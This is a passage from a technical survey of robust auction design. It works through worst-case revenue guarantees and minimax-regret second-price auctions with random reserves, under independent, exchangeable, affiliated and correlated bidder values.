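Zhang shows that no dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee more than E[v²] by constructing a correlation under which none earns more. In the simplest case, two bidders have the equal-revenue marginal F(v) = 1 − r/v, with an atom of r at 1, and the worst correlation is independence. A bidder's marginal revenue is then 0 at every value below 1 and 1 at the top, so the seller can earn at most the probability that someone has value 1, which is 1 − (1 − r)² = 2r − r² = E[v²].

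The conditions require x²f(x) to be nondecreasing for x below 1 and the marginal to put enough probability at exactly 1. A marginal that is uniform except for an atom at 1 qualifies if the atom is at least 1/4. With an atom of exactly 1/4, the guarantee is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. For a uniform marginal with no atom, Zhang recovers He and Li's reserve between 0 and 3/4, but proves it optimal only among mechanisms that never sell to anyone but a highest bidder. Zhang reports that He and Li's published article also proves optimality within this class.

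With three or more bidders, the optimality results likewise cover only mechanisms that sell to a highest bidder. Under similar conditions, the best random reserve has the distribution function r^(1/(n − 1)), which puts more weight on low reserves as the number of bidders grows. The worst correlation makes all values equal, or all equal except for a single higher one. Independence is no longer the worst case, even for equal-revenue marginals. With r = 1/2 and three bidders, the guarantee is 0.793, whereas the seller would earn 0.875 if values were independent.

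Zhang also shows that, for any marginal with a positive density on [0, 1], some second-price auction with a random reserve guarantees more revenue from two bidders than the best posted price earns from one. With uniform marginals, the auction guarantees 3/8 and the posted price earns 1/4. Bulow and Klemperer's advice to look for one more bidder therefore holds even under the worst correlation, provided the extra bidder has the same marginal and the seller sets a suitable random reserve.

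### Known means

When the seller knows only the bidders' average values, Nature is a stronger adversary because it also chooses the marginals. Che (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints*, also let Nature choose what the bidders know about one another. His comparison includes mechanisms in which truthful bidding need only be a best reply to truthful rivals, as well as equilibria of the first-price auction. He excludes only mechanisms that give the object to a bidder who has his lowest possible value and is certain to have a stronger rival.

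Within this class, a second-price auction with a random reserve is best. When all the means are equal, the worst distribution has one equal-revenue bidder and n − 1 bidders at the bottom of his range, a. Neeman found the same worst distribution for a seller who knows the distribution and sets the best reserve. In the random-reserve auction, the seller sets no reserve with probability (n − 1)/(n − 1 − ln a), and otherwise draws the reserve from [a, 1] with density proportional to 1/p. With two bidders and a mean of 1/2, a is 0.317 and she sets no reserve 47% of the time. With ten bidders and the same mean, a is 0.464 and she sets no reserve 92% of the time.

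The seller's guaranteed revenue is a. With 12 bidders and mean 0.6, she can therefore count on 0.573 without knowing the distribution. A seller who knows the distribution earns exactly the same under Neeman's worst distribution, because the random reserve and the worst distribution form a saddle point.

If the means differ, Nature never makes a bidder with too low a mean the strong one. With means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, it gives the third bidder a value of 0.1 for certain and makes exactly one of the first two strong in each draw, with a = 0.366. The first is strong more often, but the seller still gains nothing from setting different reserves for the two.

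Che shows by counterexample that the second-price auction is not optimal among all mechanisms in which truthful reporting is a best reply when rivals also report truthfully. Its optimality therefore depends on the restriction on who may receive the object.

### Pairwise independence

A seller can learn more from data on pairs of bidders than from the marginals alone, but less than the full joint distribution. An advertising platform with many past auctions could estimate the correlation between any two bidders and find none, but still not know whether the values of the whole group were independent. Gravin and Wang, in *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms*, study an adversary who must make every pair of values independent but may otherwise choose any joint distribution with the known marginals.

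For example, this adversary can give three bidders values of 0 or 1 so that the number of ones is always 1 or 3 and the four possible lists of values are equally likely. Every pair of values is independent, but a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1 only a quarter of the time. It would earn 1 half the time if the values were three independent fair coin flips.

Within the mixture or affiliated classes, this kind of adversary can choose only independent values. In a mixture, pairwise independence makes the variance of G(x) across states zero for every x, so all states have the same distribution. Affiliated values are associated, and associated values with zero covariance are independent. A seller who finds that all pairs are independent and accepts either assumption can treat the whole group as independent.

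A seller who tailors the auction to independent values can lose heavily if the values are in fact correlated. In Gravin and Wang's example, n small bidders have equal-revenue marginal distributions between 1/n and 1, and one large bidder has an equal-revenue marginal distribution between n and n², shifted up by a tiny amount. Under independence, the seller could earn more than n by offering the object to the large bidder at his lowest value, and Myerson's mechanism earns at least as much because it is optimal. It sells to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue. Unless the large bidder's value is at the top of his range, his marginal revenue is almost 0, and he loses to any small bidder with value 1.

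Nature exploits this by rarely giving two small bidders a value of 1 at the same time. With probability 1/n², every bidder has his top value. Pairwise independence then implies that otherwise either only the last bidder has his top value, with probability 1/n − 1/n², or exactly one small bidder has value 1, with total probability 1 − 1/n. Almost every sale therefore goes to a small bidder for at most 1. The other two events add about 1 each, so expected revenue stays below about 3 however large n is.

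The mechanism loses at most a constant factor if every three bidders' values must be independent. A second-price auction with one common reserve also loses at most a constant factor when values are only pairwise independent, provided every bidder's marginal revenue rises with value. If the marginal distributions are also identical, the best reserve for independent values keeps at least 1/2.63, or 38%, of the revenue that independent values would give. These results bound the loss relative to independence but do not identify the mechanism with the best guarantee.

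### Adversaries who choose what bidders know

In a dominant-strategy auction, a bidder's best strategy does not depend on beliefs about the other bidders. This requirement rules out side bets, which reduces the revenue a seller can earn when values are correlated. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely gave a reason to accept this loss in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (2007). In their model, the seller knows the distribution of the bidders' private values, but Nature chooses the bidders' beliefs about one another. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris report in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* (2019) that, under the conditions Chung and Ely gave, a dominant-strategy mechanism then has the best revenue guarantee of any mechanism.

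Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100 shows how Nature defeats the side bets. Suppose a bidder with value 100 correctly believes that his rival has 10 with probability 1/3, but a bidder with value 10 puts the chance that his rival also has 10 at 1/2, when it is really 2/3. A bet that seems fair to the bidder with value 10 must pay him as much when his rival also has 10 as it costs him otherwise. To deter a bidder with value 100 from reporting 10, the bet must cost him 15 on average, which takes stakes of 45. But the seller then pays 15 on average to each bidder with value 10. There is one such bidder on average, so her revenue falls from 70 to 55, less than the 66.7 she would earn from a reserve of 100.

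No mechanism earns more than 66.7 under these beliefs. If the seller makes a bidder with value 10 more likely to win against a given rival value, she gains at most 10 × 1/2 = 5 per unit of winning probability. But reporting 10 then becomes more attractive to a bidder with value 100, so the seller must charge that bidder less, which costs her at least 100 × 1/6, or about 16.7, per unit. She is therefore better off never selling to a bidder with value 10, which a second-price auction with a reserve of 100 achieves.

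When bidders don't know their own values, Nature can also choose how much each of them learns. Bergemann and colleagues fix the distribution of values and look for the lowest revenue across all the information bidders might have and all equilibria. The first-price auction has the highest revenue guarantee among auctions in which the highest bid always wins and which have a well-behaved equilibrium when private values are independent.

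In their example, two bidders compete for an object worth the same amount v to both, with v uniform between 0 and 1. If both know v, competition drives the price up to v, and the seller earns 1/2 on average. If one knows v and the other knows nothing, the first-price auction earns 1/3. In the worst case for the first-price auction, one bidder, chosen at random, learns v, and the other sees a lower number s, drawn so that P(s ≤ x) = √(x/v). The two signals are independent, each with distribution function √x, and the higher one always equals v.

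A bidder's signal is therefore a lower limit on the value, and it equals the value when he ties with his rival. By Milgrom and Weber's formula, each second-price bidder bids his signal, so the average price is the expected lower signal, 1/6. In the first-price auction, each bids a third of his signal, and the average price is again 1/6. With more bidders, the guarantee from the same construction rises, but only towards 1/4, half the object's expected value.

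If Nature may choose any information and any equilibrium, the second-price auction's guarantee is zero, because one bidder can bid 1 while the other bids 0, and neither gains by changing his bid. To exclude such outcomes, Bergemann and colleagues restrict Nature to the affiliated signals of Milgrom and Weber's model and to equilibria in which higher signals lead to higher bids. Under these restrictions, the second-price auction earns at least as much as the first-price auction, and the English auction at least as much as the second-price. The first-price auction never earns less than 1/6, so neither do the other two. All three earn exactly 1/6 with the signals above, which are independent and hence affiliated, so each has a guarantee of 1/6.

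Restricting signals to be affiliated thus raises the worst-case revenue of the second-price and English auctions but not that of the first-price auction, whose worst case was already affiliated. With common values, the three formats have the same revenue guarantee, with or without a reserve price. For values that are only partly common, Bergemann and colleagues need a broader definition of affiliated information and must select the equilibrium with the lowest bids.

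If bidders do know their own values, the second-price auction guarantees at least as much revenue as the first-price auction. It earns the second-highest value whatever bidders know about one another, provided nobody uses a dominated bid. The first-price auction also earns the second-highest value if everyone sees all the values, and it can sometimes earn less under other information.

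## Minimax regret when values are i.i.d., 2008 to 2022

The sellers in the last section knew something about the typical size of their bidders' values, such as the mean, so they could aim for a revenue guarantee. A seller who knows only that values are i.i.d. and lie between 0 and 1 must aim for low regret instead. Economists solved this problem for one buyer in 2008 and for any number of bidders in 2022.

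### One buyer

Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, found the random price that minimises worst-case regret when selling to one buyer. If the buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, the price has distribution function 1 + ln p and density 1/p on [1/e, 1], so the seller never charges less than 1/e, or about 0.368. Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Additively Competitive Secretaries*, draw this price by choosing α uniformly between −1 and 0 and charging e^α.

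If the buyer's value v is at least 1/e, expected revenue is

∫ p × (1/p) dp (from 1/e to v) = v − 1/e,

so the regret is 1/e for every such v. If v is below 1/e, the buyer never buys and the regret is v, which is smaller. No distribution can therefore push the regret above 1/e.

No other pricing rule has a lower worst-case regret, because the value may follow the equal-revenue distribution F(v) = 1 − 1/(ev) on [1/e, 1), with an atom of size 1/e at 1. A price p between 1/e and 1 sells with probability 1/(ep) and earns 1/e on average, and a lower price earns less. The average value is 2/e, so the seller's regret is at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e at any price.

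Mahdian and colleagues consider a seller who draws one price from the same distribution and offers it to each buyer in turn until one accepts. The object sells exactly when the highest value is at least the price, so the calculation above applies to the highest value, and the regret is at most 1/e whatever the values are. An auction among several bidders is therefore worth running only if its regret is below 1/e.

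### The regret of a second-price auction

Anunrojwong and colleagues solved the problem for n i.i.d. bidders in a paper published in *Operations Research* in 2025. They proved that a second-price auction with a suitable random reserve has the lowest worst-case regret of all dominant-strategy mechanisms, and that the worst distribution is again an equal-revenue one. They found the solution by assuming that the optimal mechanism was this kind of auction, then working out what the reserve and the worst distribution would have to be.

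Suppose the reserve has distribution function Φ, and fix the two highest values, v⁽¹⁾ and v⁽²⁾. The seller can lose money in two ways. With probability 1 − Φ(v⁽¹⁾) the reserve is above the highest value, the object goes unsold and she loses all of v⁽¹⁾. Otherwise she sells, but for less than v⁽¹⁾. Of the gap between v⁽²⁾ and v⁽¹⁾, she loses the small piece at x exactly when the reserve is below x, which has probability Φ(x). Her regret is therefore

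v⁽¹⁾[1 − Φ(v⁽¹⁾)] + ∫ Φ(x) dx (from v⁽²⁾ to v⁽¹⁾).

This holds for every list of values, so it can also be averaged over joint distributions in which values depend on one another. When values are i.i.d. with marginal F, the highest value is at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ, and exactly one bidder is above v with probability nF(v)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − F(v)]. If the reserve always lies between r and 1, the average regret is

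∫₀ʳ [1 − F(v)ⁿ] dv + ∫ᵣ¹ {[1 − Φ(v) − vΦ′(v)] [1 − F(v)ⁿ] + nΦ(v)F(v)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − F(v)]} dv.

The terms with 1 − F(v)ⁿ come from unsold objects, and the last term comes from low prices.

### How each side's best reply fixes the other's choice

A seller who draws her reserve from the whole range between r and 1 must find every reserve in it equally good. If one earned more than another against the worst distribution, she would drop the other. Suppose she raises the reserve slightly, from p to p + dp. She gains dp if exactly one bidder is above p, which has probability nF(p)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − F(p)]. She loses p if the highest value lies between the two reserves, which has probability nF(p)ⁿ⁻¹F′(p)dp. The gain and the loss balance when

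1 − F(p) − pF′(p) = 0.

The number of bidders cancels out of the condition, which means that p[1 − F(p)], the revenue from offering one bidder the price p, is the same for every p. So F must be the equal-revenue distribution, with F(v) = 1 − r/v for v from r up to 1 and an atom of size r at 1.

Nature's best reply then determines the reserve. The regret depends on F only through the number F(v) at each v, so Nature can choose that number separately for each v, as long as the results rise with v. Writing z for F(v) and setting the derivative of the regret to zero gives

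(n − 1)Φ(v) = z[1 + (n − 1)Φ(v) − vΦ′(v)].

For the solution to be z = 1 − r/v, the reserve's distribution must satisfy

Φ′(v) + (n − 1)rΦ(v) / [v(v − r)] = 1/v.

With one buyer the middle term vanishes, which leaves Φ′(v) = 1/v, the density that Bergemann and Schlag found. With more bidders, multiplying both sides by (1 − r/v)ⁿ⁻¹ turns the left side into the derivative of (1 − r/v)ⁿ⁻¹Φ(v). Integrating from r then gives

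Φ(v) = (v/(v − r))ⁿ⁻¹ ln(v/r) − Σ (1/k)(v/(v − r))ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The reserve cannot exceed 1, so Φ(1) must equal 1. This requires

(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ + ln r + Σ (1 − r)ᵏ/k = 0,

which has exactly one solution between 0 and 1/n.

### Why the answer needs checking

With one buyer, regret is linear in both the seller's price distribution and the value distribution F that Nature picks, so linear programming can solve the problem. With n ≥ 2 bidders, regret is still linear in the seller's choice but not in F, which appears raised to the power n.

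The class of i.i.d. distributions is also not convex, because averaging two of them usually produces dependent values, such as the always-equal values in the earlier 0/1 example. General theorems that guarantee a saddle point usually need a convex class, so it was not clear in advance that a saddle point existed. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* when they looked for the best revenue guarantee with i.i.d. values, and they too had to work with the distribution function point by point.

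Nature's half of the check uses the equation for Φ′. Substituting it into the regret formula turns the second integrand into Φ(v) times

(nr − v)/(v − r) + nzⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)vzⁿ/(v − r).

The derivative of this with respect to z is n(n − 1)zⁿ⁻²[1 − vz/(v − r)]. It is positive for z below 1 − r/v and negative for z above, so z = 1 − r/v is Nature's best choice at every v. These choices increase with v, so they form a proper distribution. Below r, the best choice is F(v) = 0. Hence no i.i.d. distribution causes more regret in this auction than the equal-revenue one. With one buyer the derivative is zero everywhere, which is why every value above 1/e was equally bad for the seller.

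The seller's half has to cover every dominant-strategy mechanism. Zhang's argument for two independent equal-revenue bidders works for any number of them: marginal revenue is 0 at every value below 1 and 1 at the top, so the seller's expected revenue is at most

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

the probability that at least one bidder has value 1. A second-price auction with any reserve between r and 1 earns exactly this much, because it never offers a price below r and always sells when someone has value 1.

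Under this distribution, it does not matter which bidder wins when all values are strictly between r and 1. Bachrach and colleagues point out that many mechanisms therefore earn the same maximum, including those in which truthful bidding is a best reply only to truthful rivals. Even a seller who knew the distribution could not earn more, so all the regret at the saddle point comes from not knowing the bidders' values. Assuming that marginal revenue never falls as the value rises would not help the seller, since the equal-revenue distribution has this property.

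Since every reserve earns the same against this distribution, the regret is easiest to work out for the auction without a reserve. It is the average gap between the two highest values, ∫ nF(v)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − F(v)] dv. With F(v) = 1 − r/v and the equation for r, this comes to

nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹.

The integral in Anunrojwong and colleagues' theorem simplifies to the same expression, which is also the probability that exactly one bidder has value 1.

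### Two bidders

For n = 2, the equation for the lowest reserve is 2(1 − r) + ln r = 0, so r is about 0.203. The reserve has distribution function

Φ(v) = (v/(v − r)) ln(v/r) − 1

between r and 1. Its median is about 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the price offered to a single buyer. The regret is 2r(1 − r), and since 2(1 − r) = −ln r, this equals −r ln r, or about 0.324.

Under the worst distribution each bidder has value 1 with probability 0.203 and otherwise has a value between 0.203 and 1. The higher value averages 0.689 and the seller collects 0.365. Other distributions give the seller less regret:

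- If both bidders always have the same fixed value, the regret is at most about 0.25, reached when that value is about 0.41.
- If each value is 0 or 1 on a separate fair coin flip, the regret is 0.24, compared with 0.5 without a reserve.
- If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the regret is 0.314. The seller earns 0.352, which lies between the 1/3 from no reserve and the 5/12 from the best reserve for that distribution.

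In the last case, where the distribution is ordinary, the seller gives up about 15% of the revenue she could have had in exchange for the guarantee.

### More bidders

| Bidders | Lowest reserve r | Best random reserve | No reserve | Best fixed reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.3679 | 1.0000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.3238 | 0.5000 | 0.4444 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.3093 | 0.4444 | 0.4219 |
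| 4 | 0.106 | 0.3021 | 0.4219 | 0.4096 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.2979 | 0.4096 | 0.4019 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.2896 | 0.3874 | 0.3855 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.2847 | 0.3754 | 0.3751 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.2815 | 0.3679 | 0.3679 |

The last three columns give the worst-case regret over all i.i.d. distributions on [0, 1]. With the best random reserve, adding a second bidder lowers this regret by 12%, a third by 4.5%, a fourth by 2.3% and a fifth by 1.4%. The second bidder accounts for about half of the reduction from adding an unlimited number of bidders.

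The regret does not fall to 0 as bidders are added, because the worst-case distribution depends on the number of bidders, n, and high values become rarer as n grows. Its atom at 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with nr approaching c ≈ 0.435. For any fixed distribution, the regret would fall to 0 even without a reserve, because the two highest values both approach the top of the range. With uniform values, for example, the average gap between them is 1/(n + 1).

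In a very large auction, the number of bidders with values above x then follows a Poisson distribution with mean c/x. The probability that no bidder has a value above 1/2 is about 42%, that exactly one does is 36%, and that two or more do is 22%. The seller therefore often has one strong bidder and no strong rival to push up the price. With 100 bidders, about 96 have values below 0.1. The limiting regret is ce⁻ᶜ, or about 0.2815, which is again the probability that exactly one bidder has value 1.

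Reserves therefore remain useful however many bidders there are. The random reserve tends to fall as bidders are added, but it doesn't shrink to 0. It exceeds 1/2 about 69% of the time with one bidder, 48% with two and still about a third of the time in the limit. Using the second-best benchmark lowers the limiting regret but does not eliminate it.

### No reserve

Without a reserve, the seller's regret is the average gap between the two highest values, ∫ nF(v)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − F(v)] dv. The integrand is largest when F(v) = (n − 1)/n, so Nature keeps F at that level from 0 up to 1. Each bidder then has value 1 with probability 1/n and value 0 otherwise. The seller loses 1 when exactly one bidder has value 1, and nothing in other cases, so her worst-case regret is

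((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is 1/2 with two bidders and falls towards 1/e.

### A fixed reserve

A fixed reserve p protects the seller when there is a single strong bidder, but it tells Nature exactly where to put the other values. Nature gives each bidder a value just below p with probability q and a value of 1 otherwise. If all values are just below p, nobody buys and the seller loses almost p. If exactly one bidder has value 1, he pays p and she loses 1 − p. If two or more have value 1, she loses nothing. The regret is therefore close to

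pqⁿ + (1 − p)nqⁿ⁻¹(1 − q).

Raising the reserve increases the first loss and reduces the second. At the best reserve the two events are equally likely, so qⁿ = nqⁿ⁻¹(1 − q), which gives q = n/(n + 1). This is nature's best q when the reserve is p = 1/(n + 1), and the worst-case regret is then (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. For two bidders, the reserve is 1/3 and the regret is 4/9. Nature can get arbitrarily close to 4/9 but cannot reach it, because a bidder with a value of exactly 1/3 would buy.

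The best fixed reserve with n bidders gives the same worst-case regret as no reserve with n + 1 bidders. Anunrojwong and colleagues compare this with Bulow and Klemperer's result that an extra bidder is worth more than the best reserve. Bulow and Klemperer keep the distribution the same when the bidder joins, whereas here Nature picks a new one.

Bachrach and colleagues explain that a random reserve is harder to exploit because values bunched just below one reserve hurt the seller only when she draws a reserve above them, and she often draws a lower one. With two bidders, the distribution that causes a regret of 0.444 with a reserve of 1/3 causes only about 0.31 with the best random reserve. With three bidders, randomising lowers the worst-case regret by 27% compared with the best fixed reserve and by 30% compared with no reserve.

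With any finite number of bidders, a second-price auction with a fixed reserve, or with none, has a worst-case regret above 1/e. A seller who draws one random price and offers it to her bidders in turn has a worst-case regret of at most 1/e. If she cares only about the worst case, she does better with this random price, even though it ignores the competition between her bidders, than with an auction whose reserve is predictable.

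### A wrong ceiling

All these auctions depend on the upper bound the seller assumes for the values, which may be wrong. Anunrojwong and colleagues computed the worst-case regret when the assumed bound differs from the true one. With two bidders, assuming a bound 20% too high raises the worst-case regret by 16.3%, and assuming one 20% too low raises it by 7.3%.

With one buyer, a ceiling that is too low increases regret much more. If the seller thinks that no value exceeds 0.8 when values can reach 1, she never charges more than 0.8. Her regret when the buyer's value is 1 is then 0.8/e + 0.2, or about 0.49, which is 34% more than 1/e. With two bidders, the price can still rise above 0.8 because the second-highest bid may exceed any reserve she would set.

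## What each kind of dependence adds to the adversary's power, 2020 to 2025

With two bidders whose values are i.i.d., the best auction limits the seller's worst-case regret to 0.324. Anunrojwong and colleagues also consider larger classes of distributions, in which one bidder's value may depend on another's. The regret stays at 0.324 if the adversary may choose any mixture of i.i.d. values, or any distribution that is both exchangeable and affiliated. If the distribution only has to be exchangeable, or only has to be affiliated, the regret rises to 1/e, about 0.368, the same as with a single bidder. This pattern holds for any larger number of bidders.

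All of these classes contain the i.i.d. equal-revenue distribution, and no dominant-strategy mechanism does better against it than the best random reserve. The question for each class is whether some other distribution in it causes more regret in the seller's auction.

### Mixtures of i.i.d. values

Regret is an average over the possible lists of values, so a mechanism's regret under a mixture is the average of its regrets in the hidden states:

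Regret(m, F) = ∫ Regret(m, G) dμ(G),

where Regret(m, G) is the regret of mechanism m when all values are independent draws from G. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so some single G causes at least as much regret as the mixture. Nature can choose that G for certain, so mixing gains it nothing.

The market in the earlier example is either strong, with values uniform between 0.4 and 1, or weak, with values uniform between 0 and 0.6. With two bidders and a fixed reserve of 1/3, the seller's regret is 0.200 in the strong market and 0.152 in the weak one, so it is 0.176 if the two are equally likely. The adversary can raise it to 0.200 by making the market strong for certain.

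The argument does not depend on the mechanism, so allowing mixtures does not change the worst-case regret of any mechanism, including second-price auctions with or without a fixed reserve.

It matters that Nature moves second. Suppose there is one buyer, and Nature can only choose a fixed value for him. If Nature moved first, the seller would charge exactly that value and have no regret, so Nature would gain a great deal by randomising. When the seller moves first, Nature can use a fixed value to bring the seller's regret to 1/e or arbitrarily close to it, whatever random price she has chosen.

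Nature must also be able to choose any single state of the mixture by itself. In He and Li's model, the seller knows the marginal distribution of each bidder's value, and with three or more bidders the worst mixture is not i.i.d. Nature cannot keep only the worst state of that mixture, because a single state would have the wrong marginal.

### The regret formula for dependent values

Affiliated values need a different argument, because an affiliated distribution need not be a mixture of i.i.d. ones. Let Hₙ(p) be the probability that all n values are at most p, and Hₙ₋₁(p) the probability that n − 1 particular bidders all have values of at most p. If the distribution is exchangeable, Hₙ₋₁(p) is the same whichever bidder we leave out.

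The difference Hₙ₋₁(p) − Hₙ(p) is the probability that the omitted bidder is above p and all the others are not. Any of the n bidders could be the one above p, so exactly one bidder is above p with probability n[Hₙ₋₁(p) − Hₙ(p)]. For a reserve with distribution function Φ on [r, 1], the regret is then

∫₀ʳ [1 − Hₙ(v)] dv + ∫ᵣ¹ {[1 − Φ(v) − vΦ′(v)] [1 − Hₙ(v)] + nΦ(v)[Hₙ₋₁(v) − Hₙ(v)]} dv.

This is the i.i.d. formula with Hₙ in place of Fⁿ and Hₙ₋₁ in place of Fⁿ⁻¹. A higher Hₙ₋₁ always raises the regret, because its coefficient nΦ(v) is never negative. Nature therefore tries to make n − 1 bidders weak as often as possible without making all n weak, which leaves one strong bidder and nobody to push up the price.

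### The lemma on highest values

Exchangeability and affiliation together limit how far Nature can push the two probabilities apart. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that, for every p,

Hₙ(p)^(1/n) ≥ Hₙ₋₁(p)^(1/(n − 1)).

For i.i.d. values both sides equal F(p).

To prove the inequality, fix p and call a bidder high if his value exceeds p and low otherwise. These labels are still affiliated and exchangeable. As before, let uₖ be the probability of one particular list with k high bidders. Then Hₙ = u₀, and Hₙ₋₁ = u₀ + u₁ because the omitted bidder may be low or high.

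Now apply the affiliation inequality to two lists. In one, the first k bidders are high. In the other, only bidder k + 1 is high. Their componentwise minimum has no high bidders and their maximum has k + 1, so

uₖu₁ ≤ u₀uₖ₊₁.

Starting from k = 1 and applying this repeatedly gives u₁ᵏ ≤ u₀ᵏ⁻¹uₖ. There are C(n, k) lists with k high bidders, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bidders out of n, and the probabilities of all lists add up to 1. Therefore

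u₀ⁿ⁻¹ = Σ C(n, k) u₀ⁿ⁻¹uₖ ≥ Σ C(n, k) u₀ⁿ⁻ᵏu₁ᵏ = (u₀ + u₁)ⁿ,

where k runs from 0 to n and the last step is the binomial theorem. So Hₙⁿ⁻¹ ≥ Hₙ₋₁ⁿ, and taking roots gives the lemma.

The inequality is easier to picture if the seller learns one by one whether the bidders' values are low. Under affiliation, each low value makes it more likely that the next is low too. In the earlier example with two bidders, both values are low with probability 0.4, both are high with probability 0.3, and each mixed case has probability 0.15. Bidder 1's value is therefore low with probability 0.55. If it is low, bidder 2's value is low with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.73. The two sides of the lemma's inequality are √0.4 = 0.63 and 0.55.

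### Why the i.i.d. worst case is still the worst

Let G(p) = Hₙ(p)^(1/n), which is a distribution function on [0, 1]. The highest of n independent draws from G has the same distribution as the highest of the dependent values, so the benchmark and the chance of selling at any reserve are the same in both cases. Only Hₙ₋₁ can differ. It equals Gⁿ⁻¹ for the independent draws and, by the lemma, is at most Gⁿ⁻¹ for the dependent values. A higher Hₙ₋₁ means more regret, so the independent draws cause at least as much regret as the dependent values.

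In a second-price auction with reserve p, the seller collects p whenever the highest value reaches p, plus any excess of the second-highest value over p. Independent draws from G give the same revenue from the reserve but a lower second-highest value on average, which accounts for the difference.

So for every exchangeable, affiliated distribution there is an i.i.d. one that is at least as bad for the seller, and the best random reserve already limits her regret under all i.i.d. distributions to the minimax level. Anunrojwong and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently, by substituting the lemma into the regret formula for the best random reserve and maximising the integrand over Hₙ(v) at each v. The maximum is again at (1 − r/v)ⁿ, the value for independent equal-revenue draws. They believe their paper was the first to study affiliated values under worst-case regret.

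The same reasoning covers a second-price auction with any fixed reserve p. For two or more bidders, its worst-case regret over i.i.d. distributions, over mixtures, and over exchangeable, affiliated distributions is

(1 − p)ⁿ(n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / [(1 − p)n − p]ⁿ⁻¹

for p up to 1/2, and p for higher reserves. With two bidders and a reserve of 0.2, this is about 0.457. In Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023), in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, where the seller also knows a lower limit on the values, they remark that the results for i.i.d. values again carry over to both kinds of positive dependence.

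### Dependence can still raise the regret

Anunrojwong and colleagues explain their result informally by what happens when values become more dependent but the marginals stay fixed. The second-highest value should move closer to the highest, which raises revenue, and the highest value falls on average, which lowers the benchmark.

With two bidders, affiliation always has both effects, since it narrows the average gap between the values without changing their average sum.

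With more bidders, dependence still lowers the benchmark. Applying the lemma to groups of one, two and more bidders gives F ≤ H₂^(1/2) ≤ … ≤ Hₙ^(1/n), so all n bidders are below p at least as often as if they were independent. But the second-highest value may also fall. For four values uniform between 0 and 1, it averages 0.6 if they are independent and 0.5 if they are always equal. The seller's regret is lower when they are equal, because the highest value falls further, from 0.8 to 0.5.

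For some marginals, though, positive dependence raises the regret. Suppose each of four bidders has value 1 with probability 3/4 and value 0 otherwise, and the seller sets no reserve. She loses 1 when exactly one bidder has value 1, which happens with probability 0.047 if the values are independent. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether all four bidders have value 1 or each independently has value 1 with probability 1/2. The marginals are the same, and the values are both affiliated and a mixture of i.i.d. values, but the expected regret rises from 0.047 to 0.125.

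The lemma compares this distribution with independent values that have the same probability of all being 0, rather than the same marginals. Here all four values are 0 with probability 1/32, so each independent value is 0 with probability (1/32)^(1/4), or 0.42. The regret from these independent values is 0.172, still far below 0.422, the worst regret that i.i.d. values can cause with four bidders and no reserve.

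Positive dependence can therefore hurt a seller who knows the marginals, as He and Li's worst-case mixtures also show. It does no further harm to a seller who knows only the ceiling on values, because Nature could already choose worse marginals with independent values.

### Symmetry alone

In *Regret Minimization and Separation in Multi-Bidder Multi-Item Auctions*, Koçyiğit, Kuhn and Rujeerapaiboon (2020) let the adversary choose any joint distribution in which no value exceeds its known upper bound. The seller has several items, and each bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of his values for the items in it. The authors prove that the seller minimizes her worst-case regret by selling each item in a separate second-price auction with a random reserve. With one item and symmetric bidders, the minimax regret is 1/e for any number of bidders.

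The seller can keep her regret to at most 1/e by using Bergemann and Schlag's random price for a single buyer as her reserve, because a second-price auction with a reserve never earns less than offering the same price to the bidders in turn. If the second-highest value, v⁽²⁾, is below 1/e and the highest is above it, the regret is exactly 1/e. If v⁽²⁾ is above 1/e, competition lowers the regret to −v⁽²⁾ ln v⁽²⁾, whatever the highest value is. For example, the regret is about 0.18 when v⁽²⁾ is 0.8.

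Nature can always force a regret of 1/e. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that an exchangeable distribution is enough:

1. Nature picks one of the n bidders at random.
2. It draws his value from the equal-revenue distribution that is worst for a seller with one buyer.
3. It gives everyone else a value of 0.

A seller might face something like this when she sells a strip of land that is useful to only one of its neighbours and doesn't know which. Bidders with a value of 0 never pay anything in a dominant-strategy mechanism. She learns from their reports who the strong bidder is but not how much he would pay, so she can only offer him a price, possibly a random one. Her regret is then at least 1/e, as with a single buyer.

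When there are many bidders, the adversary needs very little negative correlation to force a regret of 1/e. The correlation between two bidders' values is −0.82 with two bidders, about −0.10 with ten and −0.009 with a hundred. The seller is safer if she can treat her bidders as the first n members of a larger exchangeable pool. For two bidders from a pool of 100, Diaconis and Freedman's bound implies that the worst-case regret is at most 0.01 above its level for mixtures of i.i.d. values.

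Symmetry alone does not lower the worst-case regret of a second-price auction without a reserve, because the regret is 1 if one random bidder has value 1 and the others have value 0. The best fixed reserve is 1/2, which gives a worst-case regret of 1/2, as for a single buyer. Koçyiğit and colleagues show that if the bidders are symmetric, second-price auctions with fixed reserves are optimal among deterministic mechanisms.

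### Affiliation alone

Independent values are affiliated even when the bidders' marginals differ. Nature can therefore draw bidder 1's value from the same equal-revenue distribution and set every other bidder's value to 0. The seller knows in advance which bidder is strong, but she still earns at most 1/e from him, and her regret is again at least 1/e. Anunrojwong and colleagues restrict their class to symmetric distributions to prevent Nature from eliminating competition in this way.

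This means that independence is no help to the seller either, unless the bidders also have the same marginal.

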